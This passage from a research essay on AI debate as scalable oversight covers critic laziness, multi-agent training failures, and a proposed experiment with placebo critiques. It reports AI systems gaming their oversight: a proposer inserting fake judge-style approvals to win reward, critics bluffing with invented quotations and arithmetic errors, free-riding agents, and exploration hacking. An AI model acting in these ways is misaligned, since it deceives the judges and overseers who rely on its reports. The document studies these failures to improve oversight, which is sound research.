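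Debate and disagreement resolution differed in more than the cooperative framing. Cooperating advisers could change their answers, which debaters couldn't, and they also had to compare their arguments point by point. This changed the judge's task, because the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the advisers agreed on the right answer, and is weak evidence of whether the judge could recognise it.

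This allows a lot of laziness, because an adviser could end every disagreement at once by always giving way without reading anything. If the weaker adviser did this, accuracy would be close to the stronger one's 64.6%, and the method would look successful even though the weaker adviser had contributed nothing. If the stronger adviser did it, accuracy would fall to about 35%.

Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by dropping questions until each adviser was right about half the time. If one adviser always gave way, accuracy would then be about 50%, whichever adviser it was. Disagreement resolution still averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations, compared with 42% for debate. The exchange must therefore have helped the advisers sort right answers from wrong ones, though not in every combination. On Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, accuracy was only about 35%,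 so the exchange led them to the wrong answer more often than a coin toss would have.

Another of their tests comes closer to changing the attitude alone. On 126 GPQA questions, they told one adviser either to make the other feel validated and seek agreement, or to state disagreement plainly and put correctness first. The judge got 85 questions right with the ordinary instructions and between 84 and 86 with each of the others. The scores were probably this close because the instructions did not change the advisers' behaviour much. The advisers kept and abandoned right and wrong answers in about the same proportions throughout. A less likely explanation is that attitude hardly matters.

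The advantage of cooperation also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 points for the stronger ones. If a judge can follow the argument, a sustained disagreement may give it information that it would not get if the advisers settled the matter first.

### Discussion without a judge

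Much of the research on "multi-agent debate" uses no judge. Several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and take a majority vote. Researchers usually don't instruct the models to oppose each other or reward them for exposing errors. This setting differs from AI debate, but it lets researchers separate the effect of extra answers from the effect of exchanging arguments.

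In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared a group's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds of discussion. They tested groups of three agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on common-sense questions, general knowledge and school mathematics. Each result is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

On the mathematics problems, a single copy of Llama answered 76.4% correctly. A vote among three independent answers raised accuracy to 87.6%, but it fell to 84.2% after the three copies discussed their answers. The final gain of nearly eight points over a single copy came entirely from having three answers instead of one. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would wrongly credit it to discussion.

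Accuracy fell after discussion in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten groups on the common-sense questions. Some of the falls were within the margin of error, but a group of one Llama and two Mistrals dropped from 40% to 28% on general knowledge. Discussion did help several groups on the mathematics problems, where an agent can check another's working line by line.

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from seven benchmarks, where majority voting accounted for most of the gain usually credited to discussion. They also model discussion as a martingale, meaning that reading the other agents' answers may move an agent towards or away from the right answer, but on average leaves its belief in that answer unchanged. Under this model, discussion would need something extra, such as a push towards corrections, to improve on the vote.

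When agents in Wynn and colleagues' experiments changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce these changes. The payoff existed only in the prompt, though, so this doesn't show what would happen if developers trained the agents with that payoff.

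Some of this is relevant to judged debate, because a judge reading a critique is in much the same position as an agent reading another agent's answer. The judge may give up a correct view because someone disagrees. It may also treat agreement between two speakers as evidence even if one has only followed the other, so a lazy critic's endorsement could mislead the judge.

The result about voting applies less well to proposer-critic debate, because voting combines several complete answers to one question, while the judge in such a debate assesses a single answer. A critic can help by finding an input that breaks a program, even if it couldn't have written a correct one, and a vote among three wrong programs would not reveal that input. Researchers can still use the same control by testing whether the critic helps the judge more than an extra independent solution would, given the same amount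 of compute.

The agents' tendency to give way also has no direct counterpart in a debate with fixed positions, where a proposer that loses confidence can't switch answers and a critic that has recorded its disagreement has to stand by it. This protects the judge from seeing a disagreement disappear for bad reasons.

### Devil's advocates and second checkers

Researchers have also studied assigned opposition and second checkers in people. These studies are only analogies, because a person who disagrees with colleagues risks their goodwill, and a nurse's fatigue is not much like a model's token budget. But they separate some factors that the AI experiments do not.

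Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on business and strategic decisions found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised a recommendation than when they had only an expert's advice. This is roughly the difference between debate and a single consultant. But a devil's advocate has to produce criticisms, so the comparison can't separate the effects of a second voice, an opposing role and some examination of the proposal.

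*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which a member sincerely disagreed with the majority with groups in which a member was assigned to argue the minority side as a devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate. People may take an objection less seriously when they know that someone had to make it. If so, that is a reason to let an AI critic agree, so that people take its objections more seriously. However, the experiment measured people's thinking, not how well they detected errors.

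The evidence on second checkers is less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Where it did, double-checking had no clear association with errors: the odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. (A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the result is compatible with a useful reduction as well as with a small increase.)

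The second nurse was nearly always present, but only 36 of the required checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by stating the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. The study shows that a rule requiring a second checker may lead to very little actual checking by that person, but it included too few independent checks to show how much independence would have helped.

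Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and errors were less likely in those doses (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). They may have checked more carefully because they had decided a check was worthwhile. But nobody assigned these checks at random, so the nurses who checked more often may also have been more careful and made fewer mistakes.

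Skitka and colleagues (2000) ran a more controlled test in *Automation bias and errors*, comparing two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. Both groups used an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice. The crews were as likely as the solo operators to miss problems the aid had not reported and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. The crew members worked together rather than checking independently, and both could rely on the same aid. Training people about this over-reliance reduced how often they followed bad advice, but not how often they missed problems.

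The critic used by Elasky and colleagues was only partly independent of the proposer. Its instructions told it to attempt the problem first, but it could already see the proposer's answer. The critic's errors on the grid puzzles mostly came from adopting the proposer's view of the problem, and those on the programming problems mostly came from taking shortcuts. Withholding the answer until the critic had recorded its own attempt would make the check more independent, but the critic would then have to solve every problem from scratch.

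## Training: whether a second agent keeps contributing

Most of the critics described so far searched for flaws because a prompt told them to. Training can undo this instruction because it reinforces whatever earns reward, whether or not the model followed the instruction. The closest observed case of a trained second agent going idle comes from a system whose agents cooperate, so it only partly applies to debate.

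### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a method for training two agents to solve mathematics problems together. One agent, the planner, breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and the other, the reasoner, does the calculations. They take turns, and both are the same model with different prompts. ReMA rewards only the final answer and credits every turn by either agent equally.

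After training, the reasoner often left its turns blank or just summarised what the planner had written, and the planner did almost all the work. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who had expected turn-taking to discourage idleness because an empty message gives the next agent less to build on.

An agent's influence was measured by blocking the model's attention to one of the agent's messages and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. A small change meant the message contributed little. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew.

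They compared four versions of the pair, all built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on the 500 problems of the MATH500 test:

| Version of the pair | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, plus a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method | 78.4% |

The prompt made the reasoner more influential again, though still less than before training. (For the last version, the main results list 78.6%.)

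The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is three problems out of 500, so it is weak evidence that idleness did any harm. Averaged over all seven tests in the study, ReMA training raised the pair's accuracy from 50.2% to 52.0%. The same model trained to work alone, which is the nearest equivalent here to a proposer without a critic, reached 55.1%, three points higher than the pair with an idle member. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was less than one point. Having an idle partner apparently left the other agent less accurate than it would have been alone, perhaps because the planner was still following instructions to plan and delegate.

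### Two turns against six

Zhang and colleagues trace the idleness to a detail of the training objective. ReMA divides the update from each exchange by the number of turns in it, so that long exchanges don't dominate training. Suppose two exchanges begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. If each turn's update has size 1 before the division, it has size 1/2 afterward in the short exchange and 1/6 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces each turn of the short exchange three times as strongly, although both earned the same reward.

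Their theorem generalises this to exchanges of *S* and *L* turns, where *L* is larger. Each turn in the shorter exchange gets a bigger update whenever the longer exchange's total update, before it is divided by the number of turns, is less than *L*/*S* times the shorter one's. Early in training, exchanges with an idle reasoner had fewer turns, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that dividing by the number of turns favoured idleness.

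The theorem doesn't quite establish that, because it concerns the size of updates, and short exchanges get larger updates when they fail as well as when they succeed. If both exchanges had ended in a wrong answer, training would have discouraged the short one three times as strongly. (Zhang and colleagues write that it penalises shorter failures less, which seems to contradict their theorem.) ReMA also scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, so if short and long exchanges succeed equally often, the extra reinforcement and discouragement cancel out on average. The division would speed up a drift towards idleness only if short exchanges were already doing better.

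The experiments are better evidence that the division matters. Zhang and colleagues' method removes it and adds two rewards. One is for messages that influence what follows, with the influence averaged over similar messages from other attempts. The other is for useful restarts, in which the reasoner discards its earlier work and begins again. They then took away one change at a time:

| Version (7-billion-parameter model) | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
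|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| Full method | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| Full method, but keeping the division | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| Full method without the influence reward | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| Full method without restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

AIME24 has only 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so the larger OlympiadBench is more informative. Keeping the division lowered accuracy there by 4.5 points, and dropping the influence reward lowered it by 7. These tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show how much each change increased the reasoner's contribution.

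Removing the division could only partly fix this because the agents still shared a reward. When the planner solves a problem alone, a reasoner that writes nothing still gets full credit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this kind of free-riding as a recurring failure in multi-agent training.

### When one agent's loss is the other's gain

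A debate critic can't free-ride on the proposer in this way. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, when the proposer received a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. Suppose a planner solves 80% of problems without help, and a judge without help accepts 80% of a proposer's answers. An idle reasoner receives 0.8 on average, the same as the planner. An idle critic receives 0.2, and it can get more only by changing the judge's mind. Opposed rewards should therefore remove the main reason the reasoner stays idle.

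They don't remove every reason. Dividing by the number of turns makes no difference when every debate has the same number of messages, but it could matter again if the critic could end a debate early by conceding. A length penalty also remains a problem if it covers the critic's private reasoning.

Rare errors also remain a problem, especially when training compares several attempts at the same task. If the critic writes eight critiques of a correct answer and the judge rejects all eight, they earn the same reward and the critic learns nothing. The same happens with a wrong answer if none of the eight finds the flaw. The critic learns that searching is worthwhile only from wrong answers on which some attempts find the flaw and others miss it. If 5% of answers are wrong and half of those give mixed results, the critic learns about searching from only one question in forty. But a bluff can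 succeed on any question, including those where the proposer is right.

The third remaining cause is a judge that doesn't respond to good critiques. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer and training only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy, or too rarely changed by critiques, to reward it reliably. With such a judge, a thorough search for flaws may earn little more reward than a cursory one. Elasky and colleagues proposed that debate helps only when the judge checks the critique, and a critic in training may also need such a judge to learn to search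 at all.

A critic that has learned to defer to false claims may also be slow to recover. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that reinforcement learning corrected such a critic only gradually, and more slowly when the judge was weaker.

### What training did to debaters

The first encouraging results on trained debaters came from two-sided debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves about long reading passages. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win, but not when a consultant with no opponent had been trained to persuade them. However, the debaters had to defend assigned answers, so neither could stop contributing by agreeing with the other.

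Kenton and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They sampled eight verdicts for each exchange, and the proposer's reward was the share of those verdicts in its favour.

Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments written as if by the judge or by an opponent who could find no flaws. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

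With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy held near its peak. The proposer peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A model trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

Some of this may not be due to the critic. Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic's role, so the proposer had less chance to learn tricks in the same number of steps. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show what slower learning alone would have done. The paper also acknowledges that its analysis treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the two-point gain at the peak less certain than the reported statistics imply.

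The critic changed in the opposite way from Zhang and colleagues' reasoner. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Late in training it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way when a different prompt told it to argue against the solution. Training rewarded the critic when the proposer lost, and this reward had overridden the instruction to confirm correct solutions.

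Some of the critic's late critiques were good. In one problem, three positive numbers multiply to 1, and their sum and the sum of their reciprocals add up to 8. The task is to find the smallest possible product of those two sums. The proposer derived a lower limit for the first sum and assumed that the numbers could reach it, which gave an answer of about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that at this value the cubic equation whose solutions should be the three numbers has only one real solution, so no such numbers exist. To make that objection honestly, it had to check the step the proposer had skipped. The judge correctly ruled against the proposer, since the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

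The critic seems to have needed to keep training alongside the proposer. In preliminary runs with a critic that never changed, debate did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. An ordinary critic did help in the best-of-*N* experiments, where choosing harsher critiques added little, but best-of-*N* can only select from solutions that the untrained proposer already writes. A proposer in training can develop new tricks, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to them. Allowing draws didn't help either, possibly because a draw gives the critic a safe way to avoid looking for flaws.

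To see whether the critic kept up, Kenton and colleagues matched critics and proposers from points 5% of the training run apart. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and then levelled off. The matches showed no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared. But with versions so close together, the test might have missed a slow decline.

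### A critic that always objects

A critic that rarely concedes may still do little searching. The trained critic pointed out skipped steps, but it also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, bluffing became the critic's main tactic. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. Most of its valid objections concerned copying errors. A rebuttal from the proposer partly fixed the problem, and the judge went back to discussing the mathematics.

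Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit on the visible critique. They also describe concurrent research on an easier set of problems, in which the proposer became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

A bluffing critic may do no more work than one that always agrees, yet it would score very differently on Zhang and colleagues' measure. Hiding an all-capitals accusation from the judge could greatly change the judge's next words, so the accusation would count as highly influential. A developer who borrowed the influence reward for debate might therefore reward bluffs. To avoid this, the reward would have to depend on whether the critique moved the judge towards the truth, which the developer can check only where the answers are known.

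In principle, Kenton and colleagues can accept a critic that lies, because they would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. But they count the critic's bluffing among the main unsolved problems, partly because the length limit that contains it may also keep the critic from explaining subtle flaws. One of their tests suggests that a proposer can improve even against a bluffing critic. They told both players to mislead the weakened judge, the proposer by giving wrong answers and the critic by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. At first the critic was vague, missed obvious errors and sometimes accepted flawed mathematics. Later it made up arithmetic mistakes, and the judge believed it. Yet the proposer stopped following its instructions and reached about the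 same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

This is possible because the proposer needs only a consistent advantage from being right. Suppose bluffs cut the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 60% for correct answers and from 70% to 40% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects many correct answers, but a correct answer is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. However, bluffs may work better against some correct answers than others, such as those that rely on a step the judge can't follow. Training would then teach the proposer to avoid answers that rely on such steps, even when they are correct.

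### Showing that the critic has not given up

Kenton and colleagues write that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes this an explicit assumption. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in this case doing research inside an AI company. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote the sketch to identify what developers would still have to prove.

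Anyone relying on debate would have to prove, among other things, that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any change of strategy. Training can stall before that point. If a critic has stopped searching and small changes in its behaviour don't increase its reward, the reward levels off and training looks finished. UK AISI would accept diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs as evidence of a local equilibrium, but an idle critic could pass both checks.

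The exploration assumption is meant to close this gap by requiring evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. UK AISI is mainly concerned with exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, a critic might never use a good counterargument so that people don't learn about it. But the assumption covers missed rewards whatever the cause, so a critic that gradually stopped looking for flaws without any such motive also violates it.

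If a critic has stopped searching for flaws, the developer would need to show that it would gain very little by starting again. UK AISI suggests testing the proposer by freezing it and continuing to train the critic. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. The experiment can also expose an idle critic, because a large fall would mean that the critic had been missing objections it could have won with.

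A small fall would be less informative, because the additional training could fail for the same reasons as the original training, such as rare errors or a judge that ignores good critiques. A large fall could also come from better bluffing, so the developer would have to check whether the newly rejected answers were wrong. Another suggestion is to sample many responses from a trusted model and see how much reward the best one earns. A well-trained critic should earn at least that much, but this minimum would not reflect flaws that the trusted model never finds.

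UK AISI acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind. The word "approximate" also allows for an idle critic. Suppose the judge accepts every answer unless the critic finds a real flaw, and a search finds 60% of flaws. If 5% of answers are wrong, a critic that never searches earns 0.03 less per round than one that always does. A developer who tolerated a shortfall of 0.03 would approve the idle critic. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the developer would have to measure a difference of 0.006 to detect it.

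## How to define and test a lazy-critic condition

To measure how much debate depends on the critic's search, an experimenter has to make a critic lazy on purpose. There are many ways to do this, or at least to produce the text such a critic might write, and each changes something besides effort:

| Condition | What else changes |
|---|---|
| No critic | The judge also loses the second speaker |
| Automatic agreement | The judge hears only approval and may accept more answers, right or wrong |
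| Stock objection | The judge hears only doubt and may reject more answers, right or wrong |
| Critique written for another problem | The text doesn't fit the answer, and the judge may notice |
| Critic that can't see the answer | The critic can still work on the problem and warn of likely mistakes |
| Critic without reasoning or tools | The critic loses ability as well as effort |
| Token cap | The message may become shorter or vaguer |
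| Instruction to make little effort | The critic may play the part of a lazy reviewer |
| Training under a cost for computation | The critic's style and skills may change too |

A critic that can't see the answer can still help the judge, so it isn't a clean control. In the tree problem, it could work out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1 and advise the judge to test a smaller total. The judge might then find the bug in the program.

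A token cap on the whole response makes the critic write less as well as search less. If the cap covers only private reasoning, the critic can search in its message instead, as Arcadia Alignment's critics did. A safer design has the critic make private notes under the cap and then write a message of fixed length from those notes alone.

### Obedience, ability and effort

Telling a model to be lazy is the easiest option, but it may test the wrong thing. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compare oversight methods by telling models to argue for true or false answers. They acknowledge that such experiments depend on how well current models can simulate honest and dishonest behaviour. An instruction to be lazy has the same limitation. The model might notice the bug on its first reading but not report it because a lazy reviewer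 would have missed it, which would make it a withholding critic rather than a lazy one. It might also think at length about how to sound careless.

One check is to ask the critic privately, right after it writes its message, how likely the answer is to be correct. It should reply with only a number, because further reasoning could start a new search for flaws. If these numbers separate right answers from wrong ones much better than its messages do, the critic had information that it left out of its messages to the judge.

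Using a smaller model as the critic tests the effect of lower ability rather than lower effort. Limiting the length of the same model's notes comes closer to testing effort. But on a hard problem, a 500-token limit in effect makes a capable critic too weak for the task. On an easy problem, the critic may still find the bug within the limit, whereas one that chose not to look would miss it. A limit can therefore understate the damage from laziness on easy bugs, so the experiment also needs a condition in which the critic does no search.

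Training a critic with a penalty for computation would best reflect how laziness might arise in practice. The experimenter would compare it with a critic trained the same way without the penalty, then give both a full budget and tell them to search for flaws. If the lazy critic caught up, it had kept its ability but stopped using it; otherwise, training had probably damaged its skills. This is the most expensive option, and the experimenter can't choose in advance how lazy the critic will become, so it makes sense to start with caps.

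### Placebo critiques and filler text

In the no-search condition, the judge needs to read something that resembles a critique but contains no findings. Several similar controls used elsewhere have had effects of their own.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only the accompanying explanation. Generic explanations with no details about the item made judges slightly more likely to reject the answer. Explanations taken from another item in the same field made all 14 judges more likely to reject it, and raised the share of right answers they rejected by 30.7 percentage points, from about 23% to 54%. A mismatched critique would probably also affect judges, though perhaps differently, because these explanations were supposed to support the answer.

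Mismatched critiques also did harm in training. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to correct flawed answers using critiques, varying only the text of the critiques. On one set of competition problems, the model scored 31.7% after training with relevant critiques, 26.7% with a fixed stock sentence and 18.3% with critiques of unrelated problems. An experimenter who used unrelated critiques as the placebo would therefore measure a benefit of 13.4 points from relevant ones, compared with 5 points if the placebo were the stock sentence.

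A borrowed text can also be too relevant to work as a placebo. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat failed software calls, showed models an error message from a different call as a placebo. That call was a variation on the original with mostly the same text, so the placebo still contained much of what it was supposed to remove. A critique borrowed from a similar programming problem could likewise give the judge useful hints.

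Even meaningless text may help a model, because it gives the model more tokens to compute over. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by replacing models' written reasoning with rows of dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reported that 100 to 500 filler tokens raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on one addition task from 54% to about 72%. *Think Fast* (2026) found no overall effect of filler across its benchmarks, but some models did moderately better when the question was repeated. A judge that answers without reasoning first might gain from a long, empty critique, particularly one that restates the problem. Comparing the critique with a neutral text of the same length would show how much of any gain comes from length alone.

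The placebo critique also has to either accept or object to each answer. If the full critic objects to 30% of answers, the placebo should object to a random 30%. If the experimenter instead keeps the critic's verdicts and replaces only its reasons with padding, the objections still fall mostly on wrong answers, so the placebo gives judges the result of the critic's search. The real verdicts without reasons are still worth testing as a separate condition. If judges do as well with them as with the whole critique, they are relying on the critic's verdict and not on anything they could check.

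İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, used a rule that would suit debate. Information about an error counts as useful only if it beats both no feedback and a placebo of the same form. When small code models retried 40 hard tasks, they passed the public tests on 12 with the placebo and 10 with the real error information, so the real information failed the second requirement. İşcan did not test whether the two were equivalent, and a difference of two tasks is not enough to show whether they are.

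### Crossing role with search

The main experiment would give every judge the same answers and vary the critic's role and how much it searches for flaws. An opposing critic argues that the answer is wrong, an assessing critic decides for itself whether to agree, and an assisting critic points out what the judge should check without recommending a verdict. The search is absent, capped or full. The three roles and three search levels make nine conditions, with answer-only judging and open consultancy as baselines.

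Elasky and colleagues released their prompts and the saved outputs of each round, so a new team could reuse the proposers' programs as the answers and run only the critics and judges. One message from the critic should be enough, since later speeches did not improve the judge's accuracy in their study.

With full search, the critic might have 20,000 tokens for notes and be able to run code. With capped search, it would have 500 tokens and no tools, and with no search, its message would be a placebo. Tools change the critic's ability as well as its effort, so it would be useful to include a condition with the full token budget but no tools. Every message would be about 150 words long. A separate model could even out the messages' tone, but it shouldn't see the problem or the program, because it might then correct the critic's mistakes.

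Fixing the length at 150 words forces a critic with nothing to report to pad or bluff, when it needs only one sentence. A smaller run with no fixed length would show whether this matters. The assisting placebo may also give real help, because a generic reminder to test edge cases may be good advice. A single sentence of that kind greatly changed how often Dong's code reviewer objected.

Three differences then describe the results:

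presence = placebo critique − no critic

role = opposing critic − assessing critic, at the same level of search

search = full search − placebo critique, in the same role

The scores below are invented macro-F1 values that show how the arithmetic works:

| Role | No search | Capped search | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Assess | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Assist | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

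Suppose the judge scores 0.70 from the answer alone and 0.64 after open consultancy. For the assessing critic, presence is 0.67 − 0.70, or −0.03, and search is 0.82 − 0.67, or +0.15. They sum to the full critic's gain of 0.12. Because an empty critique slightly lowers the judge's score here, search must add more than 0.03 for the critic to improve on the answer alone.

The effect of the critic's role depends on how much the critic searched. Opposition loses five points without search, makes no difference with capped search, and gains two points with full search. This is because an opposing critic that finds nothing has to bluff, while one that finds a counterexample can use it. The average over the three levels, −1 point, therefore understates how much the role matters.

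Because of this interaction, the share of the gain that comes from search also depends on the order in which the two changes are made. Going from an assessing placebo to a fully searching opponent raises the score by 17 points. If the critic gets its search budget first, search adds 15 points and opposition adds 2. If it gets the opposing role first, opposition lowers the score by 5 points and search then raises it by 22. Both calculations are correct, so the experimenter should report all the cells.

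The retained share, which divides the lazy critic's gain by the full critic's, depends on the baseline as well. For the assessing critic, the example gives:

| Baseline | Full critic's gain | Share retained with capped search | Share retained with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (0.70) | 0.12 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| Open consultancy (0.64) | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

The critic that did no search is harmful compared with one baseline and slightly useful compared with the other. Answer-only judging is the matched control because, as with the idle critic, the judge reads no defence from the proposer. The comparison with open consultancy is still practical, since a developer may want to know whether an idle critic is better than such a defence.

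### Telling the judge about the critic's effort

An empty endorsement can do harm only if the judge gives it weight, so it matters what the judge believes about the critic. Research on document checking comes close to testing this. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had four models check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. In another condition they also saw a line from an official-looking record. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from that record, so it wrongly listed those old documents as still in force. Out of 24 such errors, the judges caught:

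| Judge | From the texts alone | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had the same evidence in both conditions, but a false all-clear made them overlook much of it. Rewording the all-clear to say only that no replacement was recorded, which was true, did not help. A lazy critic that truthfully reports finding no bugs could mislead a judge in the same way.

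Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or presenting it as an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. False alarms also returned where catches did, about documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

Judges may trust an official record more than the opinion of a model acting as critic. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), earlier verdicts influenced judges most when the prompt attributed them to a named human expert and least when it attributed them to another model, though even then the effect was substantial. A debate experiment should therefore describe the critic in the same words in every condition, except when describing its effort.

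The experimenter would show the judge each critique in two versions, one with a truthful statement of how much the critic searched for flaws and one without. If the assessing placebo scored 0.67 without the statement and 0.70 with it, misplaced trust would explain the whole three-point loss. The full critic should also be tested both ways, because a judge told that a critic was thorough may check less. Attaching false statements to some copies of the same critiques would separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the text.

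### Checking that the critic was lazy

A prompt or a cap doesn't guarantee that the critic's effort changed, so the experiment needs to measure that effort. Token counts and records of the programs the critic ran help, but a critic can use many tokens without examining anything.

The critic margin shows whether the search produced information. Before writing its message, each critic would privately record whether it thinks the answer is right, as Elasky and colleagues' critics did. This record is essential for opposing critics because their messages always object. The margin should be largest with full search and smaller under the cap. A placebo's verdicts are assigned at random, so their Youden's J should be about zero. A clearly higher value means that information has leaked into the verdicts.

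A rater who doesn't know the condition would also count how many of the critic's messages contain a testable claim, such as an input on which the program supposedly fails. The experimenter would then run the program on that input and compare the output with a reference solution's. The experimenter should score the input and the predicted output separately, because a critic can find a real failure but describe it wrongly, as the gpt-oss critic did. If the condition has worked, lazy critics should make fewer testable claims or more false ones.

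The last check is whether hiding the critique changes the judge's verdict. Verdicts can also change between identical runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared the same pairs of responses repeatedly, and its flip rate ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on another. So the experimenter should also rerun the judge with nothing changed. If 8% of verdicts change on a rerun and 20% change when the critique is hidden, the critique accounts for roughly 12 percentage points.

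Like Zhang and colleagues' influence measure, this rate shows that a critique had an effect, but not whether the effect was good. *Jagged Judges* (2026) proposes dividing changed verdicts into corrective ones (wrong to right) and corrupting ones (right to wrong). Studies should report raw counts alongside these rates, because a high rate can come from a small sample. The most striking figure in *Grounded but Not Immune* is a judge that abandoned 77% of its correct verdicts on one dataset, which was 36 of 47 items.

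A judge can also reject a wrong program for a bad reason. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge stated that a newer document had replaced the cited one. A debate experiment could similarly check whether the judge's stated reason identifies a real flaw. Otherwise, a critic could get credit for a vague objection when neither it nor the judge had found the bug.

### Right and wrong answers

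The experimenter has to report results for right and wrong answers separately, because an average can hide how the critic affects the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' study, for example, the critic's opening raised macro-F1 for both the larger Qwen pairing and Opus. The Qwen gain came mainly from the judge rejecting more wrong answers, while the Opus gain came mainly from the judge accepting more right ones.

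Cai and colleagues found an even clearer case. When an ordinary justification accompanied a wrong answer, judges were 12.7 points less likely to reject it, yet their overall accuracy fell by less than two points because they also rejected fewer right answers. The researchers used signal detection theory to separate how well a judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones from how readily it accepts answers in general. They measure the first with

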